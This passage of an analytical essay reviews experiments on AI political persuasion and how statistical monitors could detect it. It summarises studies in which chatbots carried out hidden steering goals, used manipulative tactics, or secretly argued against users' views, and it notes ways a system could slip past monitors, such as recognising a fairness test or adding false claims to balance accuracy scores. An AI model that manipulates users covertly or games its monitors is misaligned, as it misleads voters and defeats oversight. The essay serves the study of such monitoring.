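Operators can guard against this by writing down, along with each q, the evidence it rests on and what would change it. The superforecasters did something similar when they said they would revise their estimates if someone identified an ancestor of the virus or a definitive animal host, or found records of Chinese researchers ordering DNA sequences that unmistakably matched the virus. Under such a rule, the CIA's change of position would not have changed q by itself, because it brought no new intelligence. A retraction of the 2020 paper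 over its authorship would not change q either, because who wrote the paper has no bearing on where the virus came from, and the market studies came later.

The operators should also keep the original belief ratings and transcripts so that they can rerun the test when an answer changes. With a later q, a system they flagged in 2020 might pass, or one that passed might be flagged. Over several years, they could count how many of the answers they held at 98% were later abandoned. If many more than one in fifty were, the problem would be how they set their answers.

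## Election and policy chatbots: checking the claims and the tactics

Two voters who agree on every fact about the candidates can still choose differently, so a reference probability has no clear meaning for a statement such as "Harris would be the better president". Researchers who study election and policy chatbots therefore rate the accuracy of the AI's claims or count its manipulative tactics instead of judging the conversation's conclusion.

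A monitor could do the same. Its null hypothesis would be about the system's behaviour rather than users' belief drift, such as "at most 10% of the system's claims are false". The operators would still need a reference answer for whether each claim, such as "unemployment fell last year", is true, but not for which candidate is the better choice.

### Moving voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI in the months before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and to discuss either policy or the candidates' personal qualities. They instructed it to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

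The conversations lasted about eight minutes and moved people roughly three points toward the AI's candidate on a 100-point scale, according to the referees' reports *Nature* published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). People who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who talked to the pro-Trump AI. The matching figure for Trump was 2.2 points.

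The effects were larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the AI won over about 10% of people who had not initially supported its candidate. In Massachusetts, it moved support for a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. The researchers suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that further facts made less difference.

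More than a month later, about a third of the change in Americans' candidate preferences remained, based on a comparison of each person's immediate and later changes. In a direct comparison of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups, about a quarter of the original effect remained, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

Much of the AI's persuasive effect came from using facts and evidence. When the researchers told the Canadian AI not to use them, its effect on votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. In Poland, the same restriction also weakened the AI, but telling it not to tailor its arguments to the individual made no significant difference.

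A monitor with a null of zero drift would flag the pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs alike.

### More information, less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. In the first experiment, which used an older version of GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the model's effect remained a month later.

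The researchers also varied the model's strategy. Instructing it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than the plain instruction. Personalization added less than half a point. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

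But the additional claims were less reliable. When instructed to supply facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Its users therefore read roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell under this instruction, by 14 percentage points in one experiment and ten in another.

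The false claims probably didn't cause the extra persuasion. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Lin and colleagues' pro-Trump AI was less accurate than their pro-Harris AI but no more effective. David Rand, who worked on both papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

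This differs from the conspiracy experiments, where telling the AI to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories. The likely reason is that most policy positions have enough true arguments in their favour to fill a conversation, while most conspiracy theories do not.

A limit on false claims would therefore have flagged some of the most persuasive systems in these experiments, but only because they were also inaccurate. A system that made as many claims accurately might have changed people's views just as much while staying within the limit.

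### AI against expert persuaders

Newer models are more persuasive than trained people, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two over 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the issues, the researchers paid them to prepare, and the best persuaders won cash prizes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

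| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual human persuader in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average. In another study, the AI raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity.

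The AI's advantage again seems to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Participants could not tell when the claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. As in the conspiracy experiments, users' opinions of an AI are therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

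Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may matter little in the long run, but people can talk to an AI every day, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Who rates the claims

The 2025 British experiments produced 466,769 claims, too many for people to check. GPT-4o picked out the claims, and a version of it with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the comparison may be weaker evidence of how well the method works on other models.

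Lin and colleagues used a model from Perplexity, an AI search company, to rate the accuracy of each message. They validated the ratings in two ways:

- Professional fact-checkers: the researchers took 207 online articles that three fact-checkers had already rated. Perplexity's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' correlation with one another was only 0.62.
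- Ordinary voters: 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans saw AI statements from the US experiment together with Perplexity's verdicts, and said whether they agreed. For all 80 statements, average agreement was above the midpoint of the scale.

Both checks have limits. The articles were not chatbot messages, and the Perplexity model that rated them was a different version from the one used in the US experiment. The voters saw the verdict before giving their opinion, which may have swayed them. Their agreement averaged 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 6, which could hide strong agreement in one party and mild disagreement in the other. Perplexity's technology was also part of the system that wrote the messages in the US experiment, so the writing and checking systems may have made some of the same mistakes.

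### Why AIs arguing for the right scored lower

In all three countries, the AI that argued for the more right-leaning candidate received lower accuracy ratings. The table shows the gap on the 100-point accuracy scale. The figures for single messages and for Canada come from combining coefficients in the paper's regressions.

| Conversations | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| United States, whole conversation | 22.5 |
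| United States, first message | about 35 |
| United States, fourth message | about 9 |
| Poland | 6 |
| Canada | 2 |
| Canada, with the AI told to avoid facts | 7 |

The pro-Trump AI may really have made more false claims, perhaps because it had a weaker factual record to defend and so fewer true things to say. The cause could also lie in the text the models learned from. Nature Asia (2025) quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, two of the paper's referees, as writing that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'" and spread uneven inaccuracies even when the models are told to be truthful.

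The checker, or the websites it consulted, may instead have leaned left. Suppose 15% of claims are false on each side, and the checker catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims from the left and 15% of those from the right, it will report error rates of 18% for the left and 26% for the right. A high correlation with professional fact-checkers would not rule out this bias, because the fact-checkers might have the same slant.

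Some of the ratings penalize more than false facts. One pro-Trump message praised school choice and told the story of a mother whose son had benefited from a voucher. Perplexity's model gave it 20 out of 100, partly for being one-sided. Another message, which predicted that Trump's economic approach "could translate into" policies that help businesses develop cleaner technology, also got 20. Pro-Harris messages could be rated just as harshly. One that praised her transparency got zero and was labeled subjective and heavily biased. One referee asked whether a fact-checker could even rate the claim that Trump had managed the COVID response well.

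Political scientists had this argument about human fact-checkers a decade earlier. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), Uscinski and Butler objected that fact-checkers treat statements containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions. They argued that such practices leave no room for genuine disagreement about facts. In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), Amazeen replied that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralized, partly from outlets that did not check facts regularly, and presented evidence that fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent.

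Both sides have a point about the chatbot ratings. Perplexity's model rated whole messages, so a single score could cover several facts, a prediction and an opinion. The three fact-checkers in Lin and colleagues' validation data gave the same verdict on 114 of the 207 articles, and Perplexity's ratings predicted their majority verdict much better on those articles than on the other 93. Agreement is therefore highest on the easy cases, and a monitor of political conversations will see many hard ones. Even perfect agreement among fact-checkers would not rule out a shared slant.

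The pattern of the gaps gives some further evidence on whether the checker was biased. A general bias against the right would not easily explain why the gap was about ten times as large in the United States as in Canada, though a bias against Trump in particular could. But a checker that marked messages down just for their pro-Trump conclusions should have marked down the fourth message about as much as the first. On the psychedelics measure, the AI was equally accurate on both sides.

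The Canadian result points the other way. The gap widened when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts, even though an AI that avoids facts has fewer chances to get them wrong. This suggests that the ratings partly reflected tone or unsupported praise. The Polish experiment did not show the same widening, so the Canadian result may be a fluke.

The researchers also had 12 other models write opening messages for each candidate. Every model's pro-Trump messages scored lower, so the gap was not specific to one chatbot. This doesn't rule out a biased checker, because Perplexity's model rated these messages too.

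Part of the American gap is probably real, because it varied so much between settings and voters from both parties broadly accepted the verdicts. But its size is uncertain as long as one score mixes false statements with one-sided ones. Operators could get a cleaner measure by splitting messages into single claims, removing predictions and opinions, and, where possible, hiding which candidate each claim supports. They could also ask each party to nominate claims it considers clearly true and clearly false, keep those the other party agrees are true or false, and compare the checker's error rates on the two sides.

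They would then have to decide what accuracy to expect from an honest system. If they set the same limit on false claims for everyone, systems that help right-leaning users make their case may exceed it more often. If their null hypothesis is instead that the system is equally accurate on both sides, an honest system will fail whenever one side has fewer true arguments. A system could also pass this second test by adding false claims to the more accurate side.

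### Counting manipulative tactics

A system can manipulate people without saying anything false, for example by making them feel guilty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has open aims and relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. This distinction doesn't depend on which conclusion is right, so it suits disputed questions.

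The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read a set of cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one option. One version of the chatbot was told to use particular manipulative tactics, and the other was told not to deceive people or invent information.

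A judge model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had none. The researchers had tested the judge against ratings from crowd-workers and experts.

On policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other. The tactics seemed to matter more in the other domains, where the manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing beliefs about investments and at getting them to switch their preferred supplement. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently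 predict their success.

It is also unclear what rate of tactics a monitor should expect from an honest system. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If 8.8% of responses from a model told not to deceive contain a tactic, and responses are independent, a null of no tactics would flag about 37% of five-response conversations. Allowing 8.8% would be just as hard to defend, because that figure comes from a system with a hidden goal, and the study had no AI without one for comparison. Some of what a judge counts as a tactic might also be legitimate. For example, a system that accurately warns that a policy would close the local hospital may frighten people for good reason.

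*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the PUPPET framework and dataset, studied everyday advice instead of debates. The 1,035 participants chose a question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as selling a product, or well-meaning. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related claim, such as that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices.

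The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. None of the methods' scores tracked how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but some consistently overestimated and others underestimated it. The comparison with the four methods used only the size of each change, not its direction, so it does not show whether the tactics moved people toward the hidden aim.

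These weak links have two plausible explanations. Information may account for most of the persuasion, as the policy experiments suggest, so that appeals to guilt or fear add little. Or the detectors may be too crude to recognize the tactics that work. In either case, a monitor can't use a count of tactics to estimate drift. The count may still be useful, because Akbulut and colleagues regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails.

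Shen and colleagues separate whether a conversation is manipulative from whether the manipulation is wrong. The second question depends partly on whether the hidden aim benefits the user, and on a disputed subject that judgment may be as hard to agree on as the conclusion itself.

### A null hypothesis about the conversation

A null hypothesis about the system's claims is more practical to test than one about drift. The test needs only transcripts, so the operators don't have to survey users before and after each conversation. It works on a single issue and for either side of it. It can also be quick. Suppose the operators tolerate a false-claim rate of 16%, the average in the 2025 British experiments, and a system's actual rate is 30%, about the rate in the most persuasive conversations there. A well-designed betting test would need about 50 claims to reject the null at the 5% level, if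 the claims were independent. Those conversations averaged 22 claims each, so two or three could be enough. In practice it would take more, because one misunderstanding can produce several false claims in the same conversation.

Such a monitor would catch a chatbot that invents statistics, whichever candidate the chatbot supports. If the monitor also counted tactics, it would catch a chatbot that threatens or shames people. It would flag these chatbots even if they changed no one's mind, or if their effects on different users cancelled out.

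Checking the claims and the tactics would miss paltering, which misleads people with a selection of true claims, and would also miss a hidden goal that the system pursues politely. Suppose a company told its assistant to make an accurate, courteous and detailed case for one party to every user who mentioned politics. If the assistant were about as persuasive as the ones in Canada and Poland, it could win over a tenth of the other side's supporters without a false claim or a manipulative tactic. A drift monitor would detect this shift, but it could not show whether the voters were better informed.

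The monitor would also reject some accurate claims. It uses the checker's search results as the standard of truth, so whoever picks the checking model in effect picks which websites count as authoritative. A checker working from official sources in the spring of 2020 would probably have rejected an accurate statement that COVID-19 could still have come from a laboratory accident.

Operators could test for one-sidedness by asking the system to argue for each party and comparing how many accurate claims it makes for each. This would expose the company in the example, unless its assistant recognized the test. But requiring both arguments to be equally long or equally strong would penalize an honest system whenever the evidence favours one side. To allow for that, operators would have to decide how strongly the evidence favours that side.

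## Comparison groups: judging drift against people who had no persuasive AI

Many of the persuasion experiments measured an AI's effect by comparing the people it talked to with people it did not try to persuade. A monitor could do the same, using the null hypothesis "the same drift as a comparison group that did not get the AI treatment under test". The operators wouldn't have to set a reference probability or rate any claims, so the test would work even for a question like which candidate would make the better president. It could also detect an assistant that politely and accurately argues for one party.

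The comparison group takes the place of the truth in this test, and the operators choose the group.

### How much people change their minds anyway

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, describe a Google DeepMind experiment with 1,173 Americans. Each participant considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They read a short factual introduction, rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

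- AI: they talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasoning. Its instructions told it not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticize their view, or try to make them less extreme.
- Writing: they answered similar questions alone, in writing.
- Video: they watched an unrelated YouTube video.

Participants then rated the policy again, discussed it for ten minutes in groups of three, and rated it one last time. The table shows how many changed their rating before the discussion, how many switched between for, neutral and against, and the average size of the changes.

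| Activity | Changed their rating | Changed position | Average change before the discussion | Average change from first to last rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

About one person in six gave a different rating after watching a video that had nothing to do with the policy. Some may have had second thoughts about the introduction, and others probably answered a little differently the second time. Without the video group, readers could easily attribute all of the 30.1% to the chatbot. Subtracting the video group's rate leaves 12.7 percentage points to explain.

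By the end, participants' average ratings had moved about a third of a point against both facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement, and the direction was the same in all three activities. A monitor with a null of zero drift would have attributed this change to the chatbot, even though it also happened without the chatbot.

### Reflection or steering

Li and colleagues say the extra changes after the AI conversation could be constructive, with people weighing other perspectives and refining their views, or undesirable steering by the AI. They argue against steering because the total change was about the same in all three groups. They think the chatbot only brought forward changes that other people made later. During the discussion, ratings moved by an average of 0.70 points in the video group and 0.55 in the AI group.

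Equal totals are weak evidence of equal drift, because they measure the size of each change but not its direction. Suppose two chatbots each change every user's rating by 0.73 points. The first raises half of the ratings and lowers the other half, while the second raises them all. Their totals are the same, but the drift is zero for the first and 0.73 points for the second.

The totals also reflect a later conversation with two other people, which could have undone some of the steering. Someone who asks a chatbot about Medicaid at home doesn't usually debate it with two strangers afterward, so the average signed change immediately after the AI conversation is more relevant for a monitor.

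The direction of the final ratings is better evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion. All three members of each discussion group had done the same activity, so everyone in the AI groups had been exposed to the chatbot. If the chatbot had pushed them strongly to one side, the discussion would probably not have removed every trace of that push. A weak push could still have gone undetected, and how weak it would have to be depends on the number of participants.

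### Detecting a small effect

The usual way to compare effects across different scales is to divide them by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. Call the result d. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because d is squared, an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

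A recent field experiment produced effects at both ends of this range. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot unmodified. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

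Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. By the formula, a monitor would need about 13,600 people per group to detect the effect of the secret persuasion and about 120 per group to detect that of the open conversation.

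With three equal groups, Kalla would have had about 1,050 people in each. A simple comparison of that size has only about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034, and its margin of error is about ±0.085. It could therefore rule out an effect near 0.36, which supports the paper's title, but it couldn't distinguish the secret persuasion from no effect. Using people's earlier answers would make the comparison more precise, but even if those answers had a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, the monitor would need about 4,900 people per group to detect the effect reliably, more than the whole experiment had.

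The reflection study had about 390 people per activity, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. It would almost certainly have missed steering as weak as Kalla's secret persuasion. The same caution applies to *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), in which people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Neither ChatGPT's advice nor another person's changed their decisions, but with roughly 140 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

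Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is a good reason not to apply the 21-point figure to everyday use. However, the 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the modified chatbot, including any who never raised the subject. If only one user in ten had raised it and the others had not changed, the effect on that tenth would have been 0.34, about as large as that of the open conversation. A low average can mean that the persuasion was weak or that few people encountered it, and a company could expose more people to it by making its chatbot bring up politics more often.

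Small effects can also matter at scale, since a shift of one percentage point among ten million users amounts to 100,000 people. Shortly before Kalla's results came out, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion* that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. That may be true of large effects, but detecting a one-point shift takes a very large comparison group, so the lack of visible persuasion doesn't show that there is none.

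Average drift can also miss persuasion in a design like Kalla's, where the secret persuader argued against whatever each person believed. If half of its users supported the policy and half opposed it, equal shifts toward the other side would leave average support unchanged. A monitor would have to measure whether each person's starting view had strengthened or weakened.

That measure shows some drift even without persuasion, because people whose first answers were extreme partly through random error tend to answer closer to the average the next time. The Martingale Score has the same problem. A comparison group shows the same drift, so subtracting it removes this effect, along with the effect of news events that change everyone's views during a long study.

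### A false alarm after 300 users

A company with millions of users has enough data to detect very small effects, so its test can flag drift that honest information caused. Suppose honest information raises users' beliefs by 2.8 points, as it did for the users who gave statements a 30% chance of being true when half were true, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The operators use the anytime-valid betting test with a null of zero drift, which raises an alarm when the sceptic has turned one dollar into twenty.

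An ideal sceptic knows the true drift in advance and bets accordingly. The logarithm of her money then grows, on average, by about

½ × (2.8 / 20)² = 0.0098

per user. She needs it to reach the logarithm of 20, which is 3.0, and 3.0 divided by 0.0098 is about 300 users. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller amounts of honest drift.

| Honest drift (points) | Users before an alarm |
|---|---|
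| 2.8 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 2,400 |
| 0.5 | about 9,600 |
| 0.1 | about 240,000 |
| 0.05 | about 960,000 |

A real sceptic would take longer because she has to learn the drift from the data. A monitor tracking a few million users would still eventually flag honest systems that moved beliefs by 0.05 points.

Increasing the sample from 400 users to 40,000 would cut the standard error of the estimated drift from one point to a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still center on 2.8 points.

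A comparison group solves this only if its members get the same honest information. The sceptic can then bet on which of two people, one from each group, will move further up. If both groups drift by 2.8 points, the difference averages zero, and the chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. If the comparison group has no AI and doesn't get the information elsewhere, the difference averages 2.8 points and the test still raises a false alarm, though it takes about 610 pairs instead of 300 users because pairs are noisier. Using "the same drift as people without AI" as the null therefore means assuming that an honest AI would teach its users nothing. An interval null could allow for some teaching, but somebody would have to decide how much.

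### No AI, or another persuader

Experimenters who want to measure an AI's total effect usually compare people it tried to persuade with people who received no persuasion. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used a non-political AI chat for comparison, which also separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending time with a chatbot.

Outside an experiment, a group without AI is hard to find. People who avoid AI probably differ from those who use it, so a chatbot's operators would have to randomly assign some users to go without it. Even then, some of them would come across AI elsewhere. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites surveys in which 65% of Americans reported seeing AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. If such summaries moved the comparison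 group in the same direction as the chatbot, the measured difference would be smaller than the chatbot's actual effect.

Comparing the AI with another source of persuasion sets a more lenient standard. In the British experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than a single message from the model. This implies that the message moved them about seven points and the conversation about ten. The choice of baseline makes a similar difference in the other studies.

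| AI system | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o arguing for a political position | No persuasive conversation | about 10 points |
| GPT-4o arguing for a political position | Single message from GPT-4o | 2.9 points |
| Newer models against expert persuaders | Chat on a neutral topic | 12.9 points |
| Newer models against expert persuaders | Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| Reflection chatbot | Unrelated video | 12.7 percentage points more people changed their rating |
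| Reflection chatbot | Written reflection | 7.1 percentage points more people changed their rating |

A monitor that allowed a difference of up to five points would flag GPT-4o and the newer models if it compared them with the first baseline in each pair, but not if it used the second.

Campaign advertisements are another possible baseline, since society already tolerates them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Earlier research had claimed that language models were no more persuasive than ordinary campaigning, so older systems would have passed this test and newer ones would have failed it. But campaigns design advertisements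 to win votes, and an AI could be just as persuasive without informing anyone. A regulator could therefore use this baseline to judge whether AI adds to existing political pressure, but not whether the AI is honest.

### A neutral AI

If honest AI systems inform their users, the natural comparison is another AI that informs people without trying to persuade them. Kalla's unmodified chatbot served this purpose. The 0.034 is the additional effect of the secret instructions, so any slant in the ordinary chatbot is part of the baseline. A company that used its own standard assistant as the comparison would be assuming that assistant is honest.

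Ordinary chatbots also give different people different answers. In the CITP audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of them on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer's partisan slant. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers used the difference between the two memory-off answers as their baseline. The difference between memory-on and memory-off answers was 0.12 standard deviations larger than that baseline. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's side.

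The operators of a monitor would have to decide whether the neutral version of ChatGPT has memory on or off. If the comparison group uses it with memory on, any effect of this tailoring on beliefs becomes part of the baseline and isn't counted against the system. With memory off, the effect would be counted, but the tailoring changes answers so little that its effect on beliefs would be hard to detect.

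The default can also change quickly. In CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), the researchers repeated the audit about a week after the vote. ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers to questions about whom to vote for, compared with 2 of 576 before, and most of these answers favoured Democrats. Before the election, 78% of answers to such questions cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, but afterwards none did. The model may not have changed, because the second audit asked whom people *should have* voted for, and a chatbot may be less cautious once the polls have closed. Either way, a comparison group from October would have been out of date by mid-November.

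Operators could keep a fixed version of the neutral AI, but its knowledge would become outdated. If they instead compared each new version with the one before, a slant could build up gradually. Ten updates that each added half a point of drift would add five points in total, yet each would pass a check that tolerated differences of one point.

The chatbot in the reflection study comes closer to neutrality because its instructions are strict and public. Most participants thought it was neutral, though the conspiracy experiments showed that users are poor judges of this. But it stayed neutral partly by giving people little information. When participants asked a factual question, it suggested a web search, and they reported looking things up more often than the other groups did. Li and colleagues stress that commercial assistants differ in that they are meant to answer questions. An honest assistant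 that answered factual questions would probably cause more drift than the reflection chatbot, so a monitor that used the chatbot as its baseline could penalize the assistant for being informative.

### Balanced briefings and deliberative polls

Political scientists use deliberative polls, which James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, to find out what people would think if they were better informed. A random sample of citizens answers a survey and then reads briefing materials checked by advisers from opposing sides. They discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again. The change in their answers could serve as a null hypothesis for how people's views change when they discuss the same issue with an AI.

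The people in this baseline group learn something, which is an advantage over a group without AI. People on opposing sides can also approve the briefing before anyone knows which way it will move readers. Comparing AI users with this group would reveal whether the AI moved them much further than a fair presentation of both sides, or in the opposite direction.

People would then argue about the briefing. The reflection study's introduction to the Medicaid policy listed the 80 hours of work, study or community service required each month, the people exempt from the rule, and the 30 days allowed for submitting missing proof. It left out estimates of how many people would lose their insurance and how much money the government would save. The first estimate would probably have lowered support for the policy, and the second might have raised it. An introduction without either is not obviously more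 neutral than one with both. Li and colleagues cite research on citizen juries that found people's views changed more while they gathered information and reflected on their own than during formal discussion. If the same is true of deliberative polls, much of the baseline depends on what the briefing contains.

The choice of participants matters too. In the reflection study, discussion made people more extreme by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3 when their group had no members with opposing views. In mixed groups, the change was 0.04 and could have been due to chance. Using a poll with like-minded groups as the baseline would therefore allow an AI to make its users more extreme.

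Balance can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a user thinks a statement is 30% likely to be true, and the briefing contains one report for it and one against, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The reports cancel out, and she stays at 30% whether the statement is true or false. An honest system that passed on two such reports without selecting for balance would move users to 47.6% on average if the statement were true and 22.5% if it were false. With a strictly balanced briefing, the null is therefore zero drift again. To avoid this, the advisers would have to give more space to the side with better evidence, and on a disputed question they would disagree about which side that is.

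### Natural shifts

Researchers who study recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos people see, have faced the same problem with preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they trust to be harmless, instead of trying to define a good change, and measure how far a recommender's effects depart from them.

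Carroll and colleagues' first safe shift is no change from users' initial preferences, the equivalent of zero drift. They call it very crude because people's preferences often change without interference, and because they don't want a system that tries to keep users as they are. The second is a "natural" shift, meaning how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and process all the available content. Nobody can observe such a person, so Carroll and colleagues approximate the natural shift with a recommender that picks items at random.

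Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove users' preferences into one narrow region. Users who saw random items also changed, but in the opposite direction, so the two safe shifts differed. Training the recommender to stay close to both safe shifts raised its combined score for engagement and safety from 6.33 to 16.05. This result is partly circular, because the training rewarded the same score. Engagement itself fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30% that a company might not accept.

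The ideal version of this baseline requires knowing the truth when it is applied to beliefs. A person who had seen and understood everything relevant would know whether the food additive causes cancer, so her natural drift would be the whole distance from her starting belief to the correct answer. The random version requires only a collection of articles, but its result depends on who assembled the collection. Suppose users who give the statement a 30% chance of being true each read one article picked at random, and assume that such articles are right 70% of the time. If 60% of the articles support the statement, the users' average belief is expected to rise by 6.2 points, to 36.2%. If 20% do, it is expected to fall by 7.6 points, to 22.4%. A side that publishes more therefore gets a more favourable baseline.

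Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete, and that their method will penalize some harmless systems. They treat a large departure from those shifts as a reason to investigate further, and it is sensible to treat a monitor's alarm the same way.

Operators can use more than one baseline. The debunking experiments that New Atlas describes had two, a fact sheet and an unrelated AI chat, and a monitor could add a group that used a standard chatbot. Suppose the drift was zero after the unrelated chat, +2 points after the fact sheet and +4 after the standard chatbot. A system with a drift of +9 points would exceed all three, so people who disagreed about the right baseline could still agree to investigate it. A system at +3 would exceed only two. Operators would need a rule for such cases, agreed on by both sides before anyone saw the results.

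## Approval across opposing groups as the standard

People who disagree about a policy can still agree that an answer about it was fair. Two recent approaches use this kind of agreement as a standard in place of the truth: a proposed definition of political neutrality for AI, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A monitor that used the same standard would assess the answers users received, not the beliefs they ended up with.

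### Maximum equal approval

An AI that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects zero persuasion as a definition of neutrality and instead looks at how people on each side rate an answer.

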